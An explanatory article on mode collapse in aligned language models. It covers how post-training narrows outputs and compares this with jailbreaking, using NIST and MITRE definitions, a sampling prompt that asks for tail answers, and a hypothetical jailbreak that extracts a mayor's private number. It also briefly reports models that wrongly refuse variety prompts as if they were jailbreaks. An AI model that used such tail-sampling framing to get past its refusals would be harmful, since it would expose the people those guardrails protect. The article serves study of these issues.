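# Mode collapse in aligned language models, and how it differs from jailbreaking

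## How post-training changes the answers a model gives

A large language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further to answer questions. After this further training, a model tends to give nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same thing, even when many answers would do. Researchers call this mode collapse. For example, if someone asks for a joke about coffee ten times, most of the replies may be the same joke.

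### Probabilities, entropy and temperature

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the output is this whole set of probabilities, and that choosing one token from it is a separate step. The choice is random, and each token's chance of being chosen equals its probability. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, while after "The story begins with", many tokens each have a modest share.

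Because the model picks each token at random according to its probability, a prompt has a distribution of possible answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Suppose a model has only four jokes about coffee, A, B, C and D, and tells them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In a hundred separate requests, joke A will turn up about forty times and joke D about ten.

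The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome, here joke A. In longer texts, even the most probable string can be rare. If the likeliest token had a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, the string of those ten tokens would be the most probable one, yet it would appear only about once in 3,000 draws. People wouldn't notice a string that rare, but they do notice when many answers tell the same joke with a word changed here and there. "Mode" therefore also covers a cluster of similar answers that together hold much of the probability.

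Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times the logarithm of its inverse, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Four equally likely jokes have an entropy of 2 bits, a single certain joke has an entropy of 0, and the four jokes above have an entropy of 1.85 bits.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the software picks a joke at random. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, raises joke A's probability from 0.4 to 0.533 and lowers joke D's from 0.1 to 0.033.

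| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.723 |
| Joke B | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.229 |
| Joke C | 0.230 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| Joke D | 0.163 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.05 |

As the temperature nears zero, the probability of joke A approaches 1. Raising the temperature brings the jokes' probabilities closer together but never changes their order. In a real model, the temperature acts on each token rather than on whole jokes, so the table shows only the tendency. A high temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, along with good ones, so systems commonly discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

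Users can no longer count on being able to control temperature. Of the 205 models in the catalog used for *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 don't allow it. Twenty-seven of these are OpenAI reasoning models or members of the GPT-5 family, which reject the setting. The other six, five from Anthropic and one from Google, either reject it or accept it and ignore it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, also describes vendors moving away from user-controlled sampling.

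### The stages of training

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make that text more probable. The resulting probabilities roughly follow what people write and how often, so a high probability means typical, not correct, as Aboulalaâ points out. If a continuation fits 45 percent of the contexts of some kind, a model should write it 45 percent of the time, and one that always writes it uses it too often. A base model continues a prompt and answers it only by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if extending a list of questions.

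Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment, though real recipes don't divide so neatly. One of the best documented recipes is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the larger "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

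Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies, and only the replies count toward the training loss. SFT teaches the model to answer requests in a consistent format and gives it an initial set of skills. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used about 2.25 million, with reasoning and answers that came mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Imitation alone can narrow the distribution of answers. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each prompt has a single example answer, the loss is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of one. If the training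 set answered every request for a coffee joke with joke A, training would push the model toward A alone, whereas a set that used the four jokes equally often would push it toward a probability of 0.25 for each.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses qualities that are easier to recognize than to demonstrate, such as warmth, tact or a good joke. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that fits those choices. In the usual version, only the difference between two scores matters. If joke A scores one point above joke B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.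 Unlike imitation, RLHF evaluates whole answers and provides examples of what to avoid as well as what to do.

The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained to maximize its score without limit can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as the trained model puts its probability on answers that the starting model rarely gave. For example, if the starting model tells the four jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training it to tell only joke A produces a divergence of 0.92 (in natural logarithms), and training it to tell only joke D produces 2.30. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger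 β keeps the model closer to its start. Some authors, including Dierking and colleagues, use β for the inverse, so their larger β means a weaker penalty. This maximization problem has an exact solution, and one of the main explanations of mode collapse relies on it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of better and worse answers and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that the pairs exist before training begins, so the model does not have to generate new answers during training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built pairs for 200,000 prompts, taking the better answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. They relied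 mainly on the difference in ability between the two models rather than on human preferences. By this point, training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, but training on the pairs raised its score on the 2025 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards replaces the reward model with a program wherever a program can check the answer. The Olmo 3 team used about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, a checker compares the model's result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests; for instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the reply follows them. Open-ended chat has no such test, so another language model grades the reply between 0 and 1. The model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two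 answers out of eight are right, each right one scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The team discarded groups in which every answer earned the same reward, because they had no differences to compare.

This stage is meant to make correct answers reliable, and a plain correctness check gives no extra reward for using a second method or new wording. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from this stage to allow freer updates, and they report that training stayed stable. When they ran the stage for about three times as many steps, the AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

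Other developers arrange the stages differently. Rufus-Air, a recipe from Amazon, starts with supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use, and ends with RLHF. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, explain that checks that are hard to game come early and the preference judge comes last so that the model spends less time training on a reward it could exploit. In the final stage, the model's win rate on a creative-writing test rose from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. According to Lambert, several recent recipes train a number of specialist models from a shared start and then teach a single model to reproduce all their skills; Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

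These methods move probability toward favored answers and away from the rest, whatever order developers apply them in. Dierking and colleagues call this narrowing the intended effect of post-training, which is meant to make desirable behavior reliable and undesirable behavior rare. But it also makes answers less likely that nobody meant to discourage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed a smaller Olmo 3 model through its stages and found that the finished assistants gave less varied answers than their base model.

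### Refusals and filters

Post-training also teaches a model to decline some requests. Developers use the methods already described, but the examples pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it, or with two replies of which the safer is marked as better. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, safety prompts made up about 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score of 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after DPO and 83.6 after the extended reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning had no category of safety prompts. Training on one kind of task can evidently change behavior on another, so a model's refusals need not depend only on the examples written for safety.

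This training makes a refusal very likely in reply to certain requests, but other replies remain possible. Companies that offer a model to the public may therefore add filters, separate programs that inspect the request, the reply or both, and block what they recognize as prohibited. A guardrail is a trained refusal or a filter meant to stop a model from producing prohibited content. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to make a model produce what its guardrails exist to prevent, so asking for joke D is not a jailbreak.

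## What mode collapse means and how it was first noticed

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced a method that trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that if the generator trains too long between updates of the discriminator, it can turn many different random inputs into the same output. They called this "the Helvetica scenario". The "modes" in "mode collapse" are the clusters in a varied collection of images. A collapsed generator produces images from only some of these clusters, as *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016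 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator produces several views of the same dog.

### The observations on text-davinci-002

On November 8, 2022, a researcher writing as janus applied the term to a language model. janus, who worked at the AI alignment research startup Conjecture, compared OpenAI's davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it replied each time, in nearly the same words, that the question has no single answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent. The base model continued the same prompt in many different ways.

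At first, janus suspected that the model's stock reply to awkward questions came directly from the training examples, but a piece of fiction suggested that this explanation was incomplete. janus had the model continue a story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, written in the clipped style of the forum 4chan. In sample after sample, the narrator left when the story had barely begun, and restarting from a later line led to much the same ending. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included stories like this, so the narrowing of the model's outputs had apparently spread well beyond the tasks in the training set.

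The clearest example was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight excess on 42, whereas text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the prompt changed the most probable number, which was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most probable. One prompt, which imitated a Python session and had the model predict the output, did produce a fairly even spread. The collapse therefore depended on the form of the request, and janus found it most often with questions and instructions, the formats closest to the training data.

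### More than a lower temperature

A low temperature also makes answers more alike, and some people who heard of these results asked janus whether the training had simply had the same effect as lowering the temperature. If it had, raising the temperature would undo it. For example, if a temperature of 0.5 has sharpened the probabilities of the four coffee jokes, applying a temperature of 2 to the result restores the original probabilities exactly.

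janus tried this on the question about bugs. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, yet until the first nonsensical token it still followed the familiar formula. Some arithmetic shows why. A token with a probability of 99 percent and a single rival still has 96 percent at a temperature of 1.4 and 92 percent at 1.9. Meanwhile the thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point, each almost impossible at the normal setting, gain the most in proportion, and together they can derail the text before the sensible alternatives get much of a chance.

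janus thought the training had destroyed information that changing the temperature cannot restore. If training had moved the probabilities of the four jokes to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, jokes B, C and D would stay equally likely at every temperature, and no one could tell from the probabilities that B had once been three times as likely as D. Temperature also never changes the order of the options, yet text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, except that both favored 42. OpenAI probably built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, which weakens this comparison. janus knew this, and reported that code-davinci-002 usually ranked the numbers much as davinci did.

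The model's behavior over whole passages persuaded janus most. janus set the temperature to zero, so that the software always chose the most probable token, then altered a reply partway through and let the model continue. One alteration added a remark about people who naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked the remark into its reply, then ended with the same sentence as before, word for word, leaving each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endpoints "attractors", after the states a physical system returns to when disturbed. Another altered reply ended differently, suggesting that bugs probably are real, though the model was just as confident along the new path. janus had found no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

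A reader objected in the comments that the wide reach of the effect needed no deep explanation. If training had mainly scaled up the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, as lowering the temperature does, the effect would carry over to unfamiliar prompts too. The reader conceded that training must have done something slightly more sophisticated, because text-davinci-002 avoided some of the usual faults of text generated at temperature zero. The reordered numbers and the failed attempt to undo the effect by raising the temperature also count against this simple explanation. But janus tested only a modest number of prompts, showed the results mostly as screenshots, and didn't count how often attractors appear.

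### The correction and the 2023 reply

In the original title of the post, janus attributed mode collapse to RLHF. On November 19, eleven days later, janus published a correction on LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, explaining that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on highly scored model outputs. OpenAI kept only the model outputs that its raters had scored 7 out of 7.

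The observations were still valid, but they now showed that imitation could produce the effect without a reward model in the training loop. RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. The highly rated samples came from earlier models, and if OpenAI had trained some of those with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrowness along with their quality. janus raised this possibility, but outsiders could not check it.

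OpenAI did train the next model in the series, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, which allowed a sharper test. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a Conjecture post dated March 20, 2023, repeated janus's request for a random integer and found that the new model's answers did not concentrate on 97. On another prompt, the base model, code-davinci-002, had the lowest entropy of the three models. Across four prompts, two of them janus's, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the others.

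The two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line. janus had already found that the Python format evens out the numbers, so a lack of collapse there proves little. However, the Conjecture researchers add that their early attempts to recast the prompts as questions and answers did not produce collapse either. Their result for the lawyer story is a bigger problem for janus's account. They drew ten continuations from davinci at a temperature of 0.3, and somebody left in six of them, so an ending that had looked like a symptom of further training was also common in a base model, at least at a low temperature.

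They claimed only that nobody had given a strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from ordinary fine-tuning, which usually lacks a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They did not conclude that RLHF is harmless, and they acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared just after they wrote the post, showed a case in which RLHF did lower entropy.

A commenter under the post doubted that entropy had captured the problem. The commenter reported that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing rhymed, cheerful verse, and that ChatGPT did so even when told not to rhyme. In a few hours of trying for Japanese waka poems, the commenter got nothing usable from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. This is one person's experience, but it points to a gap in the test. The Conjecture researchers had measured how probability was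 spread over possible next tokens, and a model can vary freely at that level but still produce the same kind of text every time.

The commenter's example was a story that janus had relayed from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The plot usually moved there smoothly, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. A story with a choice between two equally likely words at each of 100 points has 100 bits of entropy and more possible versions than anyone could read. If every version ends at a wedding, though, the entropy of the ending is zero.

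The commenter proposed measuring entropy over longer stretches of text or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One of the Conjecture researchers replied that they had tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart. The exchange didn't settle the role of RLHF, partly because the two sides meant different things by "collapse".

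### Definitions now in use

The Conjecture researchers defined mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output, compared with the base model. This definition makes the effect of training easy to isolate, since the two models can be otherwise identical. However, it also counts harmless losses of entropy. An assistant that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has lower entropy than its base model because it reliably gives the correct answer.

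*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares the model with a target population, such as the people who answered a survey. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's rate by the population's to get a collision ratio. Whatever the cause, a ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, in which the model varies more than the people it is supposed to represent.

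The same model can show mode collapse by one of these standards but not by the other. In the following made-up case, an assistant tells the four coffee jokes less evenly than its base model does, but people favor joke A even more strongly than the assistant does.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.30 |
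| Assistant | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

The assistant has collapsed by the entropy measure, but its collision ratio of about 0.79 means that it tells too many different jokes compared with people. Real models also have ratios both above and below 1. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models before fine-tuning them further, and three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, with human solutions as the target, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a model gives the same answers as people. If people told joke A 80 percent of the time and a model told joke D 80 percent of the time, with the rest spread alike, the ratio would be exactly 1.

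For many requests, there is no population to compare with. Nobody has surveyed which coffee jokes people would tell, for example. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which an aligned model has collapsed when it favors a narrow set of responses over the broader space of plausible ones. This standard is the closest to the everyday complaint, but somebody has to decide which answers are plausible, and people who disagree about that may disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

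Viewpoints require a separate comparison because a model can word the same opinion in many ways without ever expressing a different one. Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" when a model's ordinary responses concentrate on one perspective and rarely express alternatives. A reply can reveal this perspective without stating it openly, through the views it mentions and those it leaves out. They distinguish default collapse from a loss of steerability, using a recipe request as an example. An assistant that suggests meat dishes by default, but switches once it learns that the user is vegan, has a narrow default and is still steerable. If it kept suggesting meat, it would have lost steerability as well. Neither condition implies the other, so a model's replies to neutral prompts cannot establish what it is able to say on request.

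*Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, defines the term more broadly, as the loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning. This includes a sameness of style that readers recognize as "ChatGPTese" in text and "the Midjourney look" in pictures. According to the essay, the problem persists because each answer on its own tends to look better than what the base model would have written, and the loss shows only across a large collection. This may also be why it took outsiders comparing many samples to notice it. Because the definition includes post-training, it cannot serve as evidence that post-training is the cause.

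Some researchers extend the term to sameness between models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that the vocabulary of poems converged both within single models and across models. All the models in the study collapsed, though in different ways, and averages over many models can hide those differences. The two kinds of sameness don't always occur together. For example, ten models might each tell only one joke, with no two telling the same one.

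One recent use of the term conflicts with the rest. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions about stable training, a sufficiently expressive model puts almost all its probability on its training examples, and calls this strict mode collapse. A model trained on four jokes would meet that definition if it told each one a quarter of the time and never told any others. Most people would call this memorization. A Wikipedia article copied on PrivacyTools distinguishes the two, saying that a model can memorize its training data without mode collapse, and that a severely collapsed model must have failed to memorize large parts of the data.

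### Model collapse and repetition loops

"Model collapse" differs from "mode collapse" by one letter and refers to a decline over several generations of models. A developer trains a second model mainly on the output of a first, then a third on the output of the second, and rare material disappears. Suppose the first model tells joke D a tenth of the time, and the second model learns from only ten of its jokes. There is a 35 percent chance that D is not among the ten, which would leave the second model with no example of D to learn from. Any later model that learns only from the second model's output would have no example either.

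Model collapse can therefore produce mode collapse, and PrivacyTools lists it as one mechanism among others. An assistant can also become narrow without model collapse, for instance by imitating a single human-written answer to each request. Some writers confuse the two terms. The blog post *the helvetica scenario* gives Goodfellow's phrase as another name for model collapse, although Goodfellow and colleagues had used it for a fault in a single generator training on real data. The two problems may also worsen each other. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, so much ChatGPT text now circulates online, and so many developers train on it, that even models without RLHF pick up its habits.

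In a repetition loop, a model writes the same few sentences again and again within a single text. Three of the ten davinci continuations of the lawyer story ended this way. The Conjecture researchers saw such loops more often in the base model than in the models with further training, the reverse of the pattern janus had described for mode collapse. A reader can spot a loop in one answer but may have to compare several answers to notice mode collapse.

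## How mode collapse differs from jailbreaking

Mode collapse and jailbreaking are, on balance, separate problems that share a mechanism. Someone who asks an assistant for a less typical joke and someone who tries to get past its refusals both want an answer that post-training has made unlikely. Researchers and journalists sometimes describe the two problems in the same words, and there are better reasons than that for treating them as one. Some requests are also hard to assign to either.

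### What counts as a jailbreak

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for example by getting around a model's refusals in order to misuse it. A direct prompting attack is one that the main user of a system carries out by sending it prompts. This is the official definition in the United States, from a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as voluntary guidance.

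MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalog of attacks, defines jailbreaking more broadly. Its definition covers any adversary who gets a model to ignore or override its guardrails and produce what it is "intended to withhold", including adversaries who alter the model itself. The adversary can be a company's own tester looking for weak points, so a jailbreak doesn't require bad intentions, but someone must be trying to get past a restriction.

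Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that make a system fail when nobody is attacking it, such as inaccuracy. Mode collapse is also outside their subject because it occurs in replies to ordinary requests, such as a request for a joke.

### The case for treating them as one

Post-training uses the same methods to make joke D unlikely as it does to make a prohibited answer unlikely. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a language model as a tree of every text it could write, in which each branch is a possible next token with its own probability. The chat assistant corresponds to certain paths through the tree, while refusals, other personas and gibberish are elsewhere in it. In this picture, a person who wants an unusual joke and a person who wants a prohibited answer both have to steer the model onto a branch that training has made unlikely.

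The sameness and the refusals also have a common origin, since the training that makes a model safe unintentionally narrows its range of answers. Rios-Sialer considers how to avoid this side effect understudied. If the same training produced both, a prompt that reverses the sameness might also partly reverse the refusals.

Requests for variety can look like jailbreaks. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompt that asks for several answers together with their probabilities, and describes it as a way to "circumvent" or "bypass" mode collapse. One version asks for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. If safety training has worked, prohibited answers are in the tails as well. The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that human raters' preference for typical text suppresses a model's knowledge without erasing it, and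 that the method works by "bypassing this suppression", which could easily be mistaken for a description of a jailbreak. VentureBeat also reports that some models mistake the more complex instructions for jailbreak attempts and refuse them.

People raise the temperature setting to get more varied answers. Vassilev and colleagues list limits on such settings among the defenses against jailbreaks, because some attacks work less well without access to them, but they acknowledge that the limits can interfere with legitimate uses. A provider may therefore have a safety reason to withhold a control that other users want for harmless purposes.

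These are good reasons to suspect that restoring variety could weaken refusals, and to test whether it does. They are weaker reasons to use one name for restoring variety and jailbreaking, because two interventions can act on the same mechanism and still have different effects.

### The case for separating them

Mode collapse is a tendency of a model, whereas a jailbreak is something a person does, so comparing them directly mixes a property with an act. The counterpart of mode collapse is a weak guardrail, and the counterpart of jailbreaking is asking for variety. A model has its tendencies whether or not anyone is using it, so it can have a weak guardrail for years without anyone jailbreaking it.

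Mode collapse also differs from jailbreaking in that the answers it makes rare are ones the developer allows. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to write a love story about a nurse. When the opening left the nurse's gender open, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples, and in some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner" the model still made the nurse a woman. No rule forbids a story about a male nurse. A user who asks for one is working against a tendency of the model, and the developer has no reason to object.

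Developers usually have no preference about which of several good jokes a model should tell. Zhang and colleagues explain mode collapse using cases like this, where many answers are equally good and the raters' preference for familiar text decides between them. For a prohibited answer, the developer has decided that refusing is better and has built training examples to teach the model to refuse. Training makes both the less familiar jokes and the prohibited answers unlikely, but the developer intended this only for the prohibited answers.

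When a user asks for variety, such as a wider range of jokes, the provider probably wants it too. In a jailbreak, the user wants something that the provider is trying to withhold, and the provider may treat the user as an opponent. Vassilev and colleagues list measures that include monitoring accounts and banning users whose intentions appear malicious, which would make little sense as a response to someone asking for another joke.

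An experiment on viewpoints gives some evidence that lost variety is usually not hidden by a guardrail. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday decisions where either side is reasonable. As training went on, the models increasingly failed to choose the answer that fitted the other side when told to do so.

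Such a failure could mean that the model won't give the answer or that it can't tell which answer the instruction calls for. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues showed the models the same questions and asked only which of the two answers expressed the viewpoint. On most of the questions where the instruction had failed, the models also failed this test. On a smaller group of questions, they recognized the right answer but hadn't given it when instructed, which is the pattern refusal would produce. If refusal were the main cause of lost variety, this group should have been the larger one.

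The remedy Dierking and colleagues tried also differed from a jailbreak. They took versions of Llama 3.1 that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow the opposing view, and trained them on questions that required only identifying which answer matched which view. The models' success at following either view on instruction rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while their default answers changed little. The training questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the gain may come from practice on a similar task, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that poor recognition caused the failures. They also trained their models on a single value at a time, which is far simpler than the training of a commercial assistant.

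### Two prompts compared

Two made-up prompts illustrate which responses a model makes likely: one asks for a joke about coffee, and the other asks for a mayor's personal cell phone number. OpenAI (2025) uses a case similar to the second in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In that case, the assistant should give out the number of the mayor's office but decline to give the personal one.

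Suppose the base model and the assistant have these probabilities for the joke, and that the assistant responds well when a user asks for something less typical.

| "Tell me a joke about coffee" | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Assistant, asked for variety | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.74 |

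Post-training has moved half of the probability onto joke A, and asking for variety moves most of it back to the other jokes. The table has no row for a jailbreak because all four jokes were acceptable throughout, so there was no restriction to bypass.

For the phone number, suppose that the assistant can refuse in three ways or else give the number.

| "What is the mayor's personal cell phone number?" | Short refusal | Refusal with a reason | Refusal with the office number | Personal number | Entropy (bits) |
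|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Assistant, asked for variety | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| Assistant, jailbroken | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Here post-training has cut the probability of the personal number from 0.70 to 0.01, as the developer intended. It has also caused mild mode collapse among the refusals by making the short one far more common than the one that offers the office number. The developer probably did not intend this, since the office number would help the user. A request for variety spreads the probability over the three refusals and leaves the personal number at 0.01, whereas a jailbreak moves the probability onto the personal number.

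The assistant's probabilities are the same for both prompts: 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. People who treat mode collapse and jailbreaking as one problem are right that nobody could tell from these figures alone whether the answer at 0.01 was a neglected joke or somebody's private number. The two answers differ because of a rule about what the assistant may say, which comes from outside the model's probabilities.

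The two problems therefore need different measurements. The jailbreak raises the share of prohibited answers from 1 percent to 90 percent but leaves the entropy at 0.61 bits, so a diversity score would not detect it. Asking for variety raises the entropy from 0.61 to 1.65 bits without changing the share of prohibited answers. Measuring diversity requires several answers to the same prompt and some way to compare them. A single prohibited answer can be enough to count a jailbreak as a success, but researchers need a judge who knows the rules to identify it.

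However, the row for variety on the phone prompt is the optimistic case. Suppose the assistant took a request for unlikely answers literally and drew only from replies with a probability below 0.10, in proportion to their probabilities. Three replies qualify, with a total probability of 0.10, and the personal number has 0.01 of that, so it would come up 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. A real model writes a new reply to the new request rather than sorting through its own probabilities, and its training to refuse still applies. The arithmetic only shows why the question was worth testing, and Zhang and colleagues report that their prompt did not reduce safety.

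The remedies also differ. Training on all four jokes equally often would help with the coffee prompt but wouldn't protect the mayor. If a filter blocked private phone numbers, the mayor would be protected, but the probability of joke A would still be 0.90. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend further safety training, tests by expert attackers and monitoring after release, none of which would make the jokes more varied. Temperature is an exception, because changing it affects both prompts.

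### Varied or collapsed, robust or breakable

Mode collapse and weak guardrails are separate problems. A model can have either, both or neither, so you can't determine how easy it is to jailbreak from the variety of its outputs alone.

| | Guardrails hold | Guardrails give way |
|---|---|---|
| Varied answers | A model that tells all four jokes about equally often, behind a filter that blocks prohibited replies | A model close to its base model, with only light training to refuse |
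| Collapsed answers | A model that gives the same harmless sentence in reply to everything | A model that always tells joke A but gives up private numbers under pressure |

The model that repeats one harmless sentence is an extreme case that nobody would pay for. In 2025, aligned models probably usually had both collapsed answers and breakable guardrails. Karouzos and colleagues cite research from that year that found very similar outputs from aligned models across many families and sizes. In the same year, Vassilev and colleagues concluded that current models remained highly vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. The loss of variety had not made the models secure. Rios-Sialer makes the related point that giving up diversity in alignment does not guarantee safety. Both aligned and base models have shown broadly malicious behavior after further training on one narrow task.

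The table shows only that these combinations of variety and robustness can exist. But the two might well rise or fall together in practice, since the same training process affects both.

A model that reliably refuses a harmful prompt also concentrates probability on one kind of response, which is what its designers want. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) treats inconsistent refusal as a fault. Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at various temperatures and random seeds. Another language model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of the 20 responses that received the most common label, so a model that refuses 14 times and complies 6 times scores 0.7. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts drew more than one kind of response. Larsen suggests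 that safety training could penalize such inconsistency, but penalizing varied responses to a request for a coffee joke would worsen mode collapse.

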